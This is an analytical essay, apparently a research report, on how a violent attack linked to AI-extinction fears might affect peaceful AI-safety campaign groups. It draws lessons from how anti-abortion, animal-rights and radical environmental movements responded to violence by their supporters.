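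Suppose a share *s* of the public can tell the peaceful groups from the attacker, and their support for those groups rises by *c* points through contrast. Everyone else lumps them together, and their support falls by *a* points. The overall change is then *s* × *c* − (1 − *s*) × *a*, which is positive only if *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*). If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half the public must see the difference. With a gain of 4 points, about what Simpson and colleagues found, and a loss of 12, as in Barcelona, more than three-quarters must. The two studies used different scales, so this example is only illustrative, but that share would be hard to reach when groups have names as similar as PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI.

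People can confuse one protest with another even when they have just read about it. Joly and colleagues had some participants read about a demonstration in a park and kept them on the page for at least 25 seconds, yet 23% of them said afterwards that the activists had blocked a street. Presumably they were drawing on the many real blockades they had seen on television. Similarly, a reader who knows only that someone who fears AI is accused of attacking Altman could read about a lawful rally and remember it as violent.

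Press coverage can blur the difference between moderate and radical groups. Researchers at the University of Hamburg found that German media covered Last Generation, which blocked roads, mainly in terms of extremism and crime, and that some right-wing outlets treated the lawful Fridays for Future in a similar way. An exploratory analysis in *Do Words Matter* (2026) suggests that hostile wording in news reports can reduce donations to moderate climate activists, because readers find the activists' behaviour less acceptable.

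Committed supporters of 15-M kept backing it after the Barcelona riot, but support fell among the rest of the public. A new movement also has fewer committed supporters, and nearly everyone is still uncommitted on AI safety. Existing members of AI safety groups will probably stay, and violence is more likely to deter people who might have joined in a year or two.

Some of the research is more encouraging. If people judge groups by their tactics rather than their demands, a group that behaves very differently from the accused man need not lose support for sharing his fear of extinction. PauseAI can point to the clearest difference, because it refuses to break any law. Stop AI has a harder task, since it has to explain why chaining a door shut is very different from setting fire to a gate. The two groups' dispute over lawbreaking may help PauseAI distinguish itself, though in the fracking experiment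 moderates who had split from the radicals gained little.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit from "calling attention to radical flanks". That may be sensible advice after a blockade, but following it after an attempted killing would be distasteful and would invite the distrust that Yudkowsky says falls on factions that seem to gain from violence.

Measuring the effect of a future attack would require a survey taken beforehand. Ostarek and colleagues had one because they knew in advance when the motorway blockade would begin. Researchers won't have such notice of an attack, so they would have to ask the same few thousand people every few months whether they had heard of PauseAI and Stop AI, what they thought of each, and whether they knew the difference.

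## How anti-abortion, animal and environmental groups handled violence by supporters

Researchers have barely tested how an attack on a person affects peaceful campaigners for the same cause, so the best evidence comes from movements that have experienced one. In the United States, some supporters of the anti-abortion, animal rights and radical environmental movements turned to murder, firebombing or sabotage. Lawful groups in these movements differed in what they condemned, whether they softened their language and whether they helped the police.

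### Why abortion is the closest parallel

Someone who thinks abortion is murder believes that a legal mass killing is happening in their own state and that they know which clinics are responsible. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction are making a similarly grave claim, but about the future.

Anti-abortion leaders had a harder argument to answer than AI campaigners do. Eliezer Yudkowsky can say that attacking an AI researcher would achieve nothing, but killing an abortion doctor can prevent some abortions, at least for a while. In 2009 Scott Roeder murdered George Tiller, one of the few American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy. Tiller's family closed his clinic, and Wichita, Kansas, had no abortion provider until 2013. Leaders could not rely on the claim that such violence achieves nothing, so they had to call it wrong, and most did. Flip Benham, the director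 of Operation Rescue, a group known for blockading clinics, said in 1994 that nobody has the right to make himself "judge, jury, and executioner".

Very few opponents of abortion ever killed anyone over it. Between 1993 and 2015, attacks on American abortion clinics and their staff killed eleven people. Courts convicted six men, and judges found a seventh, accused of three of the deaths, unfit to stand trial. Polls suggest that tens of millions of Americans regarded abortion as murder in those years. If there were 30 million of them, these seven men amount to about one in four million.

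Lesser violence was much more common than killing. For *Abortion Clinics* (1998), GAO, the audit agency of Congress, surveyed 42 clinics that had had a lot of trouble. Thirty-one had received death threats between June 1992 and May 1994, and five had suffered arson. People who believe abortion is mass murder seldom kill anyone over it, but a large movement can still make it frightening to work at a clinic.

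### Gunn's murder and the man who defended it

In March 1993, Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn, an abortion doctor, during an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Gunn was the first American abortion doctor to be murdered since the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973. Christianity Today (1993) reported that virtually all the major national anti-abortion groups denounced the killing. Susan Smith of the National Right to Life Committee, the largest of them, said her side had to be unequivocal in condemning it, "as well as the violence against unborn children". Don Treshman of a smaller group, Rescue America, called the death "unfortunate" but added that more than a dozen babies would otherwise have died that day.

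Patrick Mahoney, a spokesman for Operation Rescue, asked why it had taken 20 years for someone to be killed if his group's rhetoric led to killing. People now defend AI campaigners similarly, by pointing to two decades of peaceful warnings. Mahoney's argument soon weakened, because gunmen had killed four more people at clinics by the end of 1994. The first attack may have made others easier to imagine, so a peaceful record is less reassuring after an attack has occurred.

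One of those gunmen, a former Presbyterian minister called Paul Hill, had spent more than a year publicly defending Griffin. He phoned a television talk show two days after Gunn's death and soon appeared on it as a guest. He then wrote a statement saying that "whatever force is legitimate to defend the life of a born child" is also legitimate to defend an unborn one, and that the court should acquit Griffin. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Signers* lists 34 signatories, including Hill, though some later withdrew their names.

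Other opponents of abortion tried to stop Paul Hill from advocating violence. Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994) reports that the elders of his church told him to stop defending "justifiable homicide" and excommunicated him when he refused. In April 1994, mainstream leaders met him in Chicago and tried to change his mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Suspect Has Advocated Clinic Violence* reports that Hill was telling people that spring that he did not believe God wanted him to shoot doctors himself. On 29 July, he shot and killed a doctor, John Britton, and Britton's escort, James Barrett, in Pensacola. Florida executed Hill in 2003.

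It was fair to call the 34 signers of Hill's statement a fringe, since National Right to Life had millions of sympathisers. But one of the 34, Hill himself, became a killer, compared with perhaps one in four million of the people who thought abortion was murder. The comparison is unfair to the other signers, because Hill wrote the statement. Still, praising a particular murder is surely a much stronger warning sign than believing in the cause behind it. A moderator on an AI safety forum should worry more about a member who defends the attack on Sam Altman's home than about one who expects AI to kill everyone.

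On the day of Hill's attack, fourteen anti-abortion groups held a joint press conference in Washington to condemn it. A legal organisation that had been representing him in a free-speech case dropped him the same day. But Advocates for Life Ministries, an Oregon group that had supported him, called its views on force "philosophical in nature" and said that killing Barrett was wrong, while declining to judge the killing of the doctor.

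The authorities investigated the movement despite the joint condemnation. Abortion-rights groups spoke of a national conspiracy, and Representative Charles Schumer suggested that the FBI infiltrate anti-abortion groups. Attorney General Janet Reno sent federal marshals to guard a dozen clinics and formed a task force to look for a conspiracy. According to GAO, the task force closed in early 1997 because its prosecutors thought they lacked the evidence to prove one. An investigation was reasonable after two murders by a man who had toured the country defending murder, and it helped the lawful groups more than their own statement could have.

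### Cardinal Law's pause in protests

On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot dead Shannon Lowney and Lee Ann Nichols, receptionists at two clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, and wounded five other people. In a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times (1994), National Right to Life immediately condemned the shootings "in the strongest possible terms" and said it had always opposed using violence "to fight the violence of abortion". As in 1993, it condemned the attack on the clinics while repeating its accusation against them.

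Bernard Law, the Catholic Archbishop of Boston, went further than any other leader by asking opponents of abortion to stop demonstrating outside clinics. In *Cardinal Law's Statement Asking For A Moratorium on Pro-Life Demonstrations*, he said he wanted to avoid "anything which might engender anger" and that prudence sometimes required people to give up something good. He said he was not suggesting that the protests were illegal, violent or badly motivated, and he offered times of prayer in five churches as a substitute.

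Bill Cotter, who led Operation Rescue in Boston, went to Law's house the next morning to object. He argued in Frontline's *Murder on "Abortion Row"* (1996) that if demonstrators are asked to leave the clinics after a shooting, people will naturally conclude that they helped cause it. Donald Spitz, a Virginia minister who had signed Hill's statement, thought Law would share the blame if a woman had an abortion because no protester was there to dissuade her.

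Other bishops in New England joined the pause. Cardinal John O'Connor of New York did not, but he conceded in *Cardinal O'Connor's Response to Violence at Abortion Clinics* that he might have done so had he been in Boston. Opponents gave Law little credit for his restraint. According to the Catholic League, which defends the church against critics, Planned Parenthood blamed both cardinals for the shootings in a newspaper advertisement six days later and asked how many more murders it would take to get a permanent, national moratorium.

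Cotter was right that a pause can look like an admission of guilt, but Law also gave a reason that did not depend on guilt: nobody could hear the movement's message amid violence. AI campaigners could pause protests outside a victim's workplace for the same reason. Spitz's objection would hardly apply to them, because nobody expects a person to die if protests outside OpenAI stop for a few weeks.

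### The secret talks in Boston

Law and the governor of Massachusetts also called for leaders on the two sides to talk. In July 1995, a Boston organisation that ran dialogues on divisive subjects invited six women, three from each side, to four confidential meetings. They ended up meeting for more than 150 hours over five and a half years. They kept the meetings secret until *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001) described them.

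The women wanted to understand one another, calm the public argument and reduce the risk of more shootings, not to find a compromise on abortion. They agreed not to interrupt, make personal attacks or argue for their cause. They could not agree on what to call each other, and they settled on "human fetus" as a neutral term only with some effort. Early on, they listed the words that made it hardest for them to listen. The abortion-rights leaders named "murderers" and comparisons with the Holocaust. The anti-abortion leaders named phrases such as "products of conception", which in their view hid the fact that abortion was killing.

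Frances Hogan, a lawyer on the anti-abortion side, then said in a radio interview that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. She described softer language as "better politics" as well as better manners, because it reached people who would otherwise not have listened. Zvi Mowshowitz advises AI campaigners to make almost the same distinction. Hogan's example shows that someone can do this without weakening her beliefs. All six women became firmer in their views on abortion during the talks.

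The trust between them also had practical uses. In February 1996, as Salvi's trial approached, Spitz planned to come to Boston to support what he had reportedly called Salvi's "righteous deed". The three anti-abortion leaders wrote to tell him he was not welcome in Massachusetts. He accused them of betraying the cause, but he stayed away. They also warned Nicki Nichols Gamble, the head of the state's Planned Parenthood organisation, when they thought somebody might be in immediate danger.

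Most of this account comes from the participants, who unsurprisingly thought the talks were worthwhile, but there is some outside support. A year after the shootings, a Boston Globe reporter who knew nothing of the talks wrote that some activists had lowered their voices. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *What experience in your life most shaped your view about abortion?* (2022), rhetoric in the Boston area had been toned down somewhat.

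Nobody can tell whether the talks prevented a shooting. The country had only two fatal attacks on abortion providers in the six years after Brookline. Massachusetts has about 2% of the American population, so it would have had roughly a 96% chance of seeing neither even if the six women had never met. The warnings alone made the talks worth copying. Stop AI had to alert AI companies about its missing co-founder, Sam Kirchner, in a hurry and without any agreed way of doing so. A campaign group and a company's security staff could set up a channel for warnings in an afternoon, without anyone changing their mind about AI.

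### The murder of George Tiller

When Roeder shot the abortion provider George Tiller at his church in Wichita on 31 May 2009, the main anti-abortion organisations responded quickly. National Right to Life offered its sympathy to Tiller's family and condemned such violence "regardless of motivation", according to The Hill's *Most anti-abortion rights groups condemn Tiller murder*. The American Life League said it hoped the police would catch whoever was responsible. Pro-Life Action League's *League Condemns Murder of Abortionist George Tiller* (2009) called any violence in the cause's name a betrayal, while noting that nobody yet knew the killer's motive.

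Randall Terry, who founded Operation Rescue but no longer ran it, responded to George Tiller's killing by calling him "a mass murderer" and urging activists to keep saying so. He told them to protest peacefully, but his statement did not clearly condemn the killing. Operation Rescue itself denounced "vigilantism" and a "cowardly act" that same day, according to MPR News' *Death in the name of life* (2009). A founder's words can embarrass a group long after he has left it, as Stop AI has found with Guido Reichstadter.

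Troy Newman, Operation Rescue's president, said that Roeder had never been "a member, contributor or volunteer", according to The New American's *Late-term Abortion Provider George Tiller Killed*. But the police had found the telephone number of one of the group's senior staff in Roeder's car, and she acknowledged giving him information about Tiller's court dates. The dates were public, and sharing them did not make her an accomplice. Still, Newman's statement was accurate but incomplete, and the group would have looked better if it had disclosed the contact first.

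Sixteen years after Gunn's death, and after several more murders, the national organisations promptly and routinely condemned violence, but the movement as a whole had not stopped calling doctors murderers. The only lasting change in language that was documented was among a few leaders in one city.

The killings do not seem to have ruined the movement's standing either. Gallup found that 33% of Americans called themselves "pro-life" in 1995, the year after the Brookline shootings. The figure was 51% in May 2009, three weeks before Tiller's death, and 47% that July. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so the four-point drop could easily be due to chance. In 2022, the Supreme Court overturned the ruling that had legalised abortion nationwide.

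### The FACE Act

The violence hurt the anti-abortion movement mainly in Congress. Within weeks of Gunn's murder, committees had advanced three abortion-rights bills, including one that had reportedly been stalled a week before the murder. Smith of National Right to Life accused her opponents of exploiting the death but admitted that it had made her job harder. The previously stalled bill, which would have written a right to abortion into federal law, never passed. But in May 1994 President Clinton signed another of the three, the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act.

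The act makes it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to interfere with people seeking or providing reproductive health services, or to damage a clinic. It protects peaceful picketing. A first offence of nonviolent obstruction carries up to six months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Opponents of abortion gained a majority in Congress in November 1994 and hoped to weaken the act, but the Brookline shootings happened before they could do so. Representative Robert Dornan, one of those opponents, told The Christian Science Monitor that repeal would now be difficult because of zealots "who murder in the name of life" (*Killings Spur Move to Stem Abortion Clinic Violence*).

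GAO asked its 42 clinics what they had experienced in the two years before the act and in the two years up to March 1998. The number reporting each kind of incident at least once changed as follows:

| Incident | June 1992 to May 1994 | April 1996 to March 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 27 | 6 |
| Vandalism | 36 | 19 |
| Death threats | 31 | 16 |
| Arson | 5 | 1 |
| Picketing | 41 | 42 |

Lawful protest continued while blockades nearly stopped, as the act's supporters had wanted. Thirty-five clinics credited the act with reducing or deterring incidents. The figures probably overstate the act's effect, because the auditors chose clinics that had suffered unusually badly before it, and such clinics tend to have fewer incidents later regardless. Clinics and officials also credited court orders, better security and local policing. Ten clinics thought revulsion at the violence had helped, partly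 because opponents of abortion did not want to be associated with extremists.

One anti-abortion group complained that the act had a "chilling effect" because many of its supporters would not risk federal charges. A few clinics and another representative of the movement thought the act had made the worst violence more likely by driving away peaceful protesters and leaving the extremists. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the claim resembles PauseAI's argument that peaceful movements give desperate people an alternative to violence.

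The law's targets have since changed with the administration. President Trump pardoned 23 anti-abortion activists convicted under it, and one of them, Paul Vaughn, said in July 2026 that he was also receiving a settlement from the Justice Department (Jensen, 2026, *Pro-life activist convicted of blocking abortion clinic receives DOJ settlement*). The act also covers places of worship, and in 2025 the department used it to sue pro-Palestinian protesters over a demonstration at a New Jersey synagogue. A judge dismissed the claims in October 2026 but gave the government 30 days to try again (Singh, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*). Prosecutors have also used the act against supporters of abortion rights. The Supreme Court declined to review a Florida woman's conviction in a case about vandalism at pregnancy centres (Law360, *Justices Won't Review Pregnancy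 Center Vandalism Case*).

If Congress passed a similar law to protect AI companies after an attack, it would hardly affect PauseAI, whose members already obey the law. But it would make Stop AI's main tactic a federal crime, even though Stop AI had condemned the attack too.

### The Humane Society and PETA

The contrast between groups that condemn violence and groups that refuse to is clearest in the animal rights movement. Activists use the name Animal Liberation Front when they break into laboratories and farms to free animals or destroy property. The group has no membership list, so anyone can act in its name. It claims never to harm people, though arson makes that hard to guarantee.

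Michael Markarian, executive vice president of the Humane Society of the United States, a large and wealthy charity, called violence in the name of any cause "absolutely wrong and inexcusable", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Animal Rights Activists Create PR Crisis*. In August 2008, somebody firebombed the home of a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who escaped from an upstairs window with his family, including two young children. Another fire destroyed a car at faculty housing that morning. The Humane Society gave $2,500 towards a $30,000 reward for information, which city officials announced two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials decry attacks on UC staff*.

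People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) says it uses only peaceful means, but states on its website that "we will not condemn" the Animal Liberation Front for illegal actions. InfluenceWatch, a conservative monitoring project, reports that PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk, has said she would be the last person to condemn the Front for them. It also reports that PETA gave at least $45,200 to a fund supporting Rodney Coronado, an activist prosecuted over the Front's attacks.

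PETA had something to lose by condemning the Front. In the 1980s, activists stole a university laboratory's videotapes of researchers mistreating baboons. PETA distributed the Front's press releases and staged a sit-in at a government agency, and the laboratory lost its federal funding and closed. The encyclopedia entry *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA)* notes that this made PETA look like the public face of an underground partner. AI safety organisations gained nothing they wanted from the attack on Altman's home, so they have no similar reason to avoid condemning it.

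The Humane Society's reward angered others in the animal movement. Steven Best, a radical academic, accused it of "treachery and complicity" and asked people to send their money elsewhere. He argued that the Front could not have carried out the Santa Cruz attack, because its rules forbid endangering people. That kind of dissociation is worthless, since the same reasoning would clear the Front of responsibility for any injury. Jerry Vlasak, a spokesman for radical activists, instead called the researcher's children legitimate targets, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Animal Activists Accused of Attempted Murder*.

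The reward did not fully satisfy the society's critics either. In First Things' *Animal Rights Leader Slams HSUS for Offering Reward to Catch Terrorists*, a hostile columnist applauded the society's opposition to terrorism but dismissed the reward as a token from an organisation with more than $200 million. The reward was about a thousandth of one percent of that amount. But the columnist could no longer accuse the society of silence, and Best's fury was better evidence of its sincerity than the money was. If a group's condemnation of violence annoys nobody who approves of violence, it may not have told the group's own supporters anything new.

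### Earth First!, the arsons and "ecoterrorism"

Earth First!, a radical environmental movement founded in 1980, became known for sabotage, including tree spiking (driving metal into trees to deter logging). In 1987, a saw at a Californian mill struck a spike and badly injured a worker, George Alexander. Nobody proved who had put the spike there, and the culprit may have had no connection with Earth First!, but the public blamed the movement.

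Judi Bari, a carpenter and union organiser, was then building Earth First! in northern California. She wanted loggers and mill workers as allies against the timber companies, but could hardly recruit them while activists were endangering their lives. In spring 1990, she and other organisers in northern California and southern Oregon publicly renounced tree spiking. They were planning a summer of mass protests and required participants to remain nonviolent. Earth First! had no central leadership, so they could speak only for their region, and some activists elsewhere thought they were giving up an effective tactic.

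Bari had renounced sabotage more clearly than almost anyone in her movement, but within weeks investigators took her for a terrorist. On 24 May 1990, a bomb exploded in her car in Oakland and crippled her. The police and the FBI arrested her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, on suspicion of transporting the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, and nobody has identified the bomber. In 2002, five years after Bari died of cancer, a federal jury awarded her estate and Cherney $4.4 million for violations of their constitutional rights.

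From the mid-1990s, small groups of other activists in the United States, using the name Earth Liberation Front, burned timber offices, car dealerships and unfinished houses. Their best-known fire, at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, in 1998, did about $12 million of damage. Large environmental organisations such as the Sierra Club condemned the arsons. The police broke up the main group only after one of the arsonists agreed to record his friends. In 2007, a judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between about three and thirteen years in prison, and treated some of their crimes as terrorism.

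The term "eco-terrorism" came from opponents of environmentalism, long before most of the fires. Ron Arnold, a writer who campaigned for loggers, miners and ranchers, used it in a magazine article in 1983. The FBI later adopted a definition that covered attacks on property as well as on people. In May 2005, a senior FBI counterterrorism official told senators that the two Fronts and similar movements were among the most serious domestic terrorism threats (Lewis, 2005). Steins (2005) pointed out in *FBI Targets Eco-Terrorists* that they had not killed anyone.

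By then, opponents of abortion had killed seven people in the United States, yet no word comparable to "ecoterrorist" had become common for their movement. Abortion-rights groups and newspapers called the killers terrorists, but Congress named the resulting law after access to clinics. Whether a label spreads evidently depends on more than how much violence there is or how firmly the peaceful groups condemn it. A label is also more likely to spread if opponents have a catchy word ready and officials repeat it. "Doomer" is mocking, but it does not accuse anyone of a crime. AI safety organisations should object early to any word that combines their cause with terrorism, because it would be very hard to get rid of once it appeared in police manuals.

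### The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act

In 2006, Congress replaced most of the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. *The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act*, a chapter from a book critical of the law, describes the new title as a shift from protecting businesses to pursuing activists. The act applies to anyone who sets out to damage or interfere with an animal business, such as a farm, laboratory or zoo, and who intentionally damages property or makes a person reasonably fear death or serious injury. It also covers conspiracies and attempts. Congress specified that the act does not prohibit peaceful picketing or other speech that the First Amendment protects.

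The Humane Society had condemned violence but was still drawn into the debate over eco-terrorism. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing, *Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front* (2005), includes a letter from the Humane Society's president and a statement from PETA's lawyer.

Prosecutors have rarely used the act, and mostly against people accused of releasing animals or destroying property. The case involving conduct closest to peaceful protest followed the Santa Cruz firebombings. In 2009, prosecutors charged four activists who had chanted, marched and written in chalk outside the homes of University of California researchers, and who were accused of helping to make leaflets naming some of the researchers. Nobody charged the four with the firebombings. In 2010, a federal judge dismissed the case because the indictment did not explain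 what each activist had done that was criminal.

Five other activists then challenged the act itself, saying it had frightened them out of lawful protests. A federal appeals court dismissed their suit in 2014. It held that the act did not cover the peaceful activity they had in mind, so their fear of prosecution was too speculative.

So no court has used the act to punish a group for lawful campaigning, but some protesters have been prosecuted under it, and it has perhaps persuaded others to stay at home. Investigations covered more activists than convictions did. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI inquiries into groups including PETA and Greenpeace. He did not find that agents had chosen the groups for their opinions, but he thought the grounds for some inquiries were weak, and he criticised the FBI for classifying some nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism.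 AI groups that block doors could be classified the same way, even if the law never mentions AI.

### The three movements compared

| Question | Anti-abortion | Animal rights | Radical environmentalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters did | Eleven killings from 1993 to 2015; arson and threats | Firebombs and break-ins; no known deaths in the United States | Sabotage and arson; no known deaths |
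| Who condemned it, and when | Most national groups, usually the same day; a few activists defended it | The Humane Society, within days at Santa Cruz; PETA refuses | Bari's region renounced spiking three years after a worker's injury; large groups condemned arson |
| Change in language | Softer among leaders in Boston; little change elsewhere | No clear change | Bari's groups appealed to timber workers as allies |
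| Help for police or targets | Boston leaders warned Planned Parenthood of danger | The Humane Society contributed to a reward | An arsonist turned informant |
| Law | FACE Act, 1994 | Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, 2006 | Long sentences, some for terrorism |
| Public standing | Support recovered and later grew | Both groups remained large | "Ecoterrorism" entered common speech |

The table records what happened, but it can't show what disavowals achieved, because there is no otherwise identical movement that stayed silent to compare against. The Humane Society and PETA are the closest to a controlled comparison, since they faced the same underground activists in the same years. The Humane Society condemned the activists' property crimes and PETA refused to. Both survived, which suggests that refusing to condemn property crime need not destroy an organisation. But the Humane Society was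 already more respectable and PETA has always sought out controversy, so nobody can say how much their responses contributed to the difference in their reputations.

Disavowal may have had some small, specific results. Spitz stayed away from Boston after the leaders' letter, Gamble received warnings, and some clinics thought that opponents of abortion had become less willing to join disorderly protests. These results could have other explanations; Spitz, for example, might have changed his plans anyway. There is no sign that condemnations stopped determined killers. Hill killed two people even though his church and colleagues had confronted him in person, a much stronger step than issuing a press release.

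Disavowals also did not keep Congress from acting. The laws applied to conduct such as blockades and threats, whatever a protester's group had said about violence. AI groups still have reason to condemn attacks, because it is right and because silence would look bad, but they should not expect much legal protection in return.

AI safety organisations also differ from these movements in ways that limit what they can learn from them:

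- The deaths they fear are in the future. An opponent of abortion thinks people are dying today, whereas an AI campaigner can still hope that a law will come in time.
- AI campaigners can call an attack futile as well as wrong, which anti-abortion leaders mostly could not.
- Opponents of abortion had churches, with ministers who knew their members and could discipline them. PauseAI knew the accused man from 34 messages.
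- Clinics and laboratories are spread across the country and their staff are mostly unknown. AI companies are few, and a handful of famous people represent them, which makes those people easier to single out but also easier to protect.
- Hill gathered 33 other signatures in defence of a murder. No AI safety organisation has published anything similar about the attack on Altman's home.
- The older movements each faced a series of attacks over many years. AI safety organisations have one attack to answer for, by a man whom no court has yet convicted.
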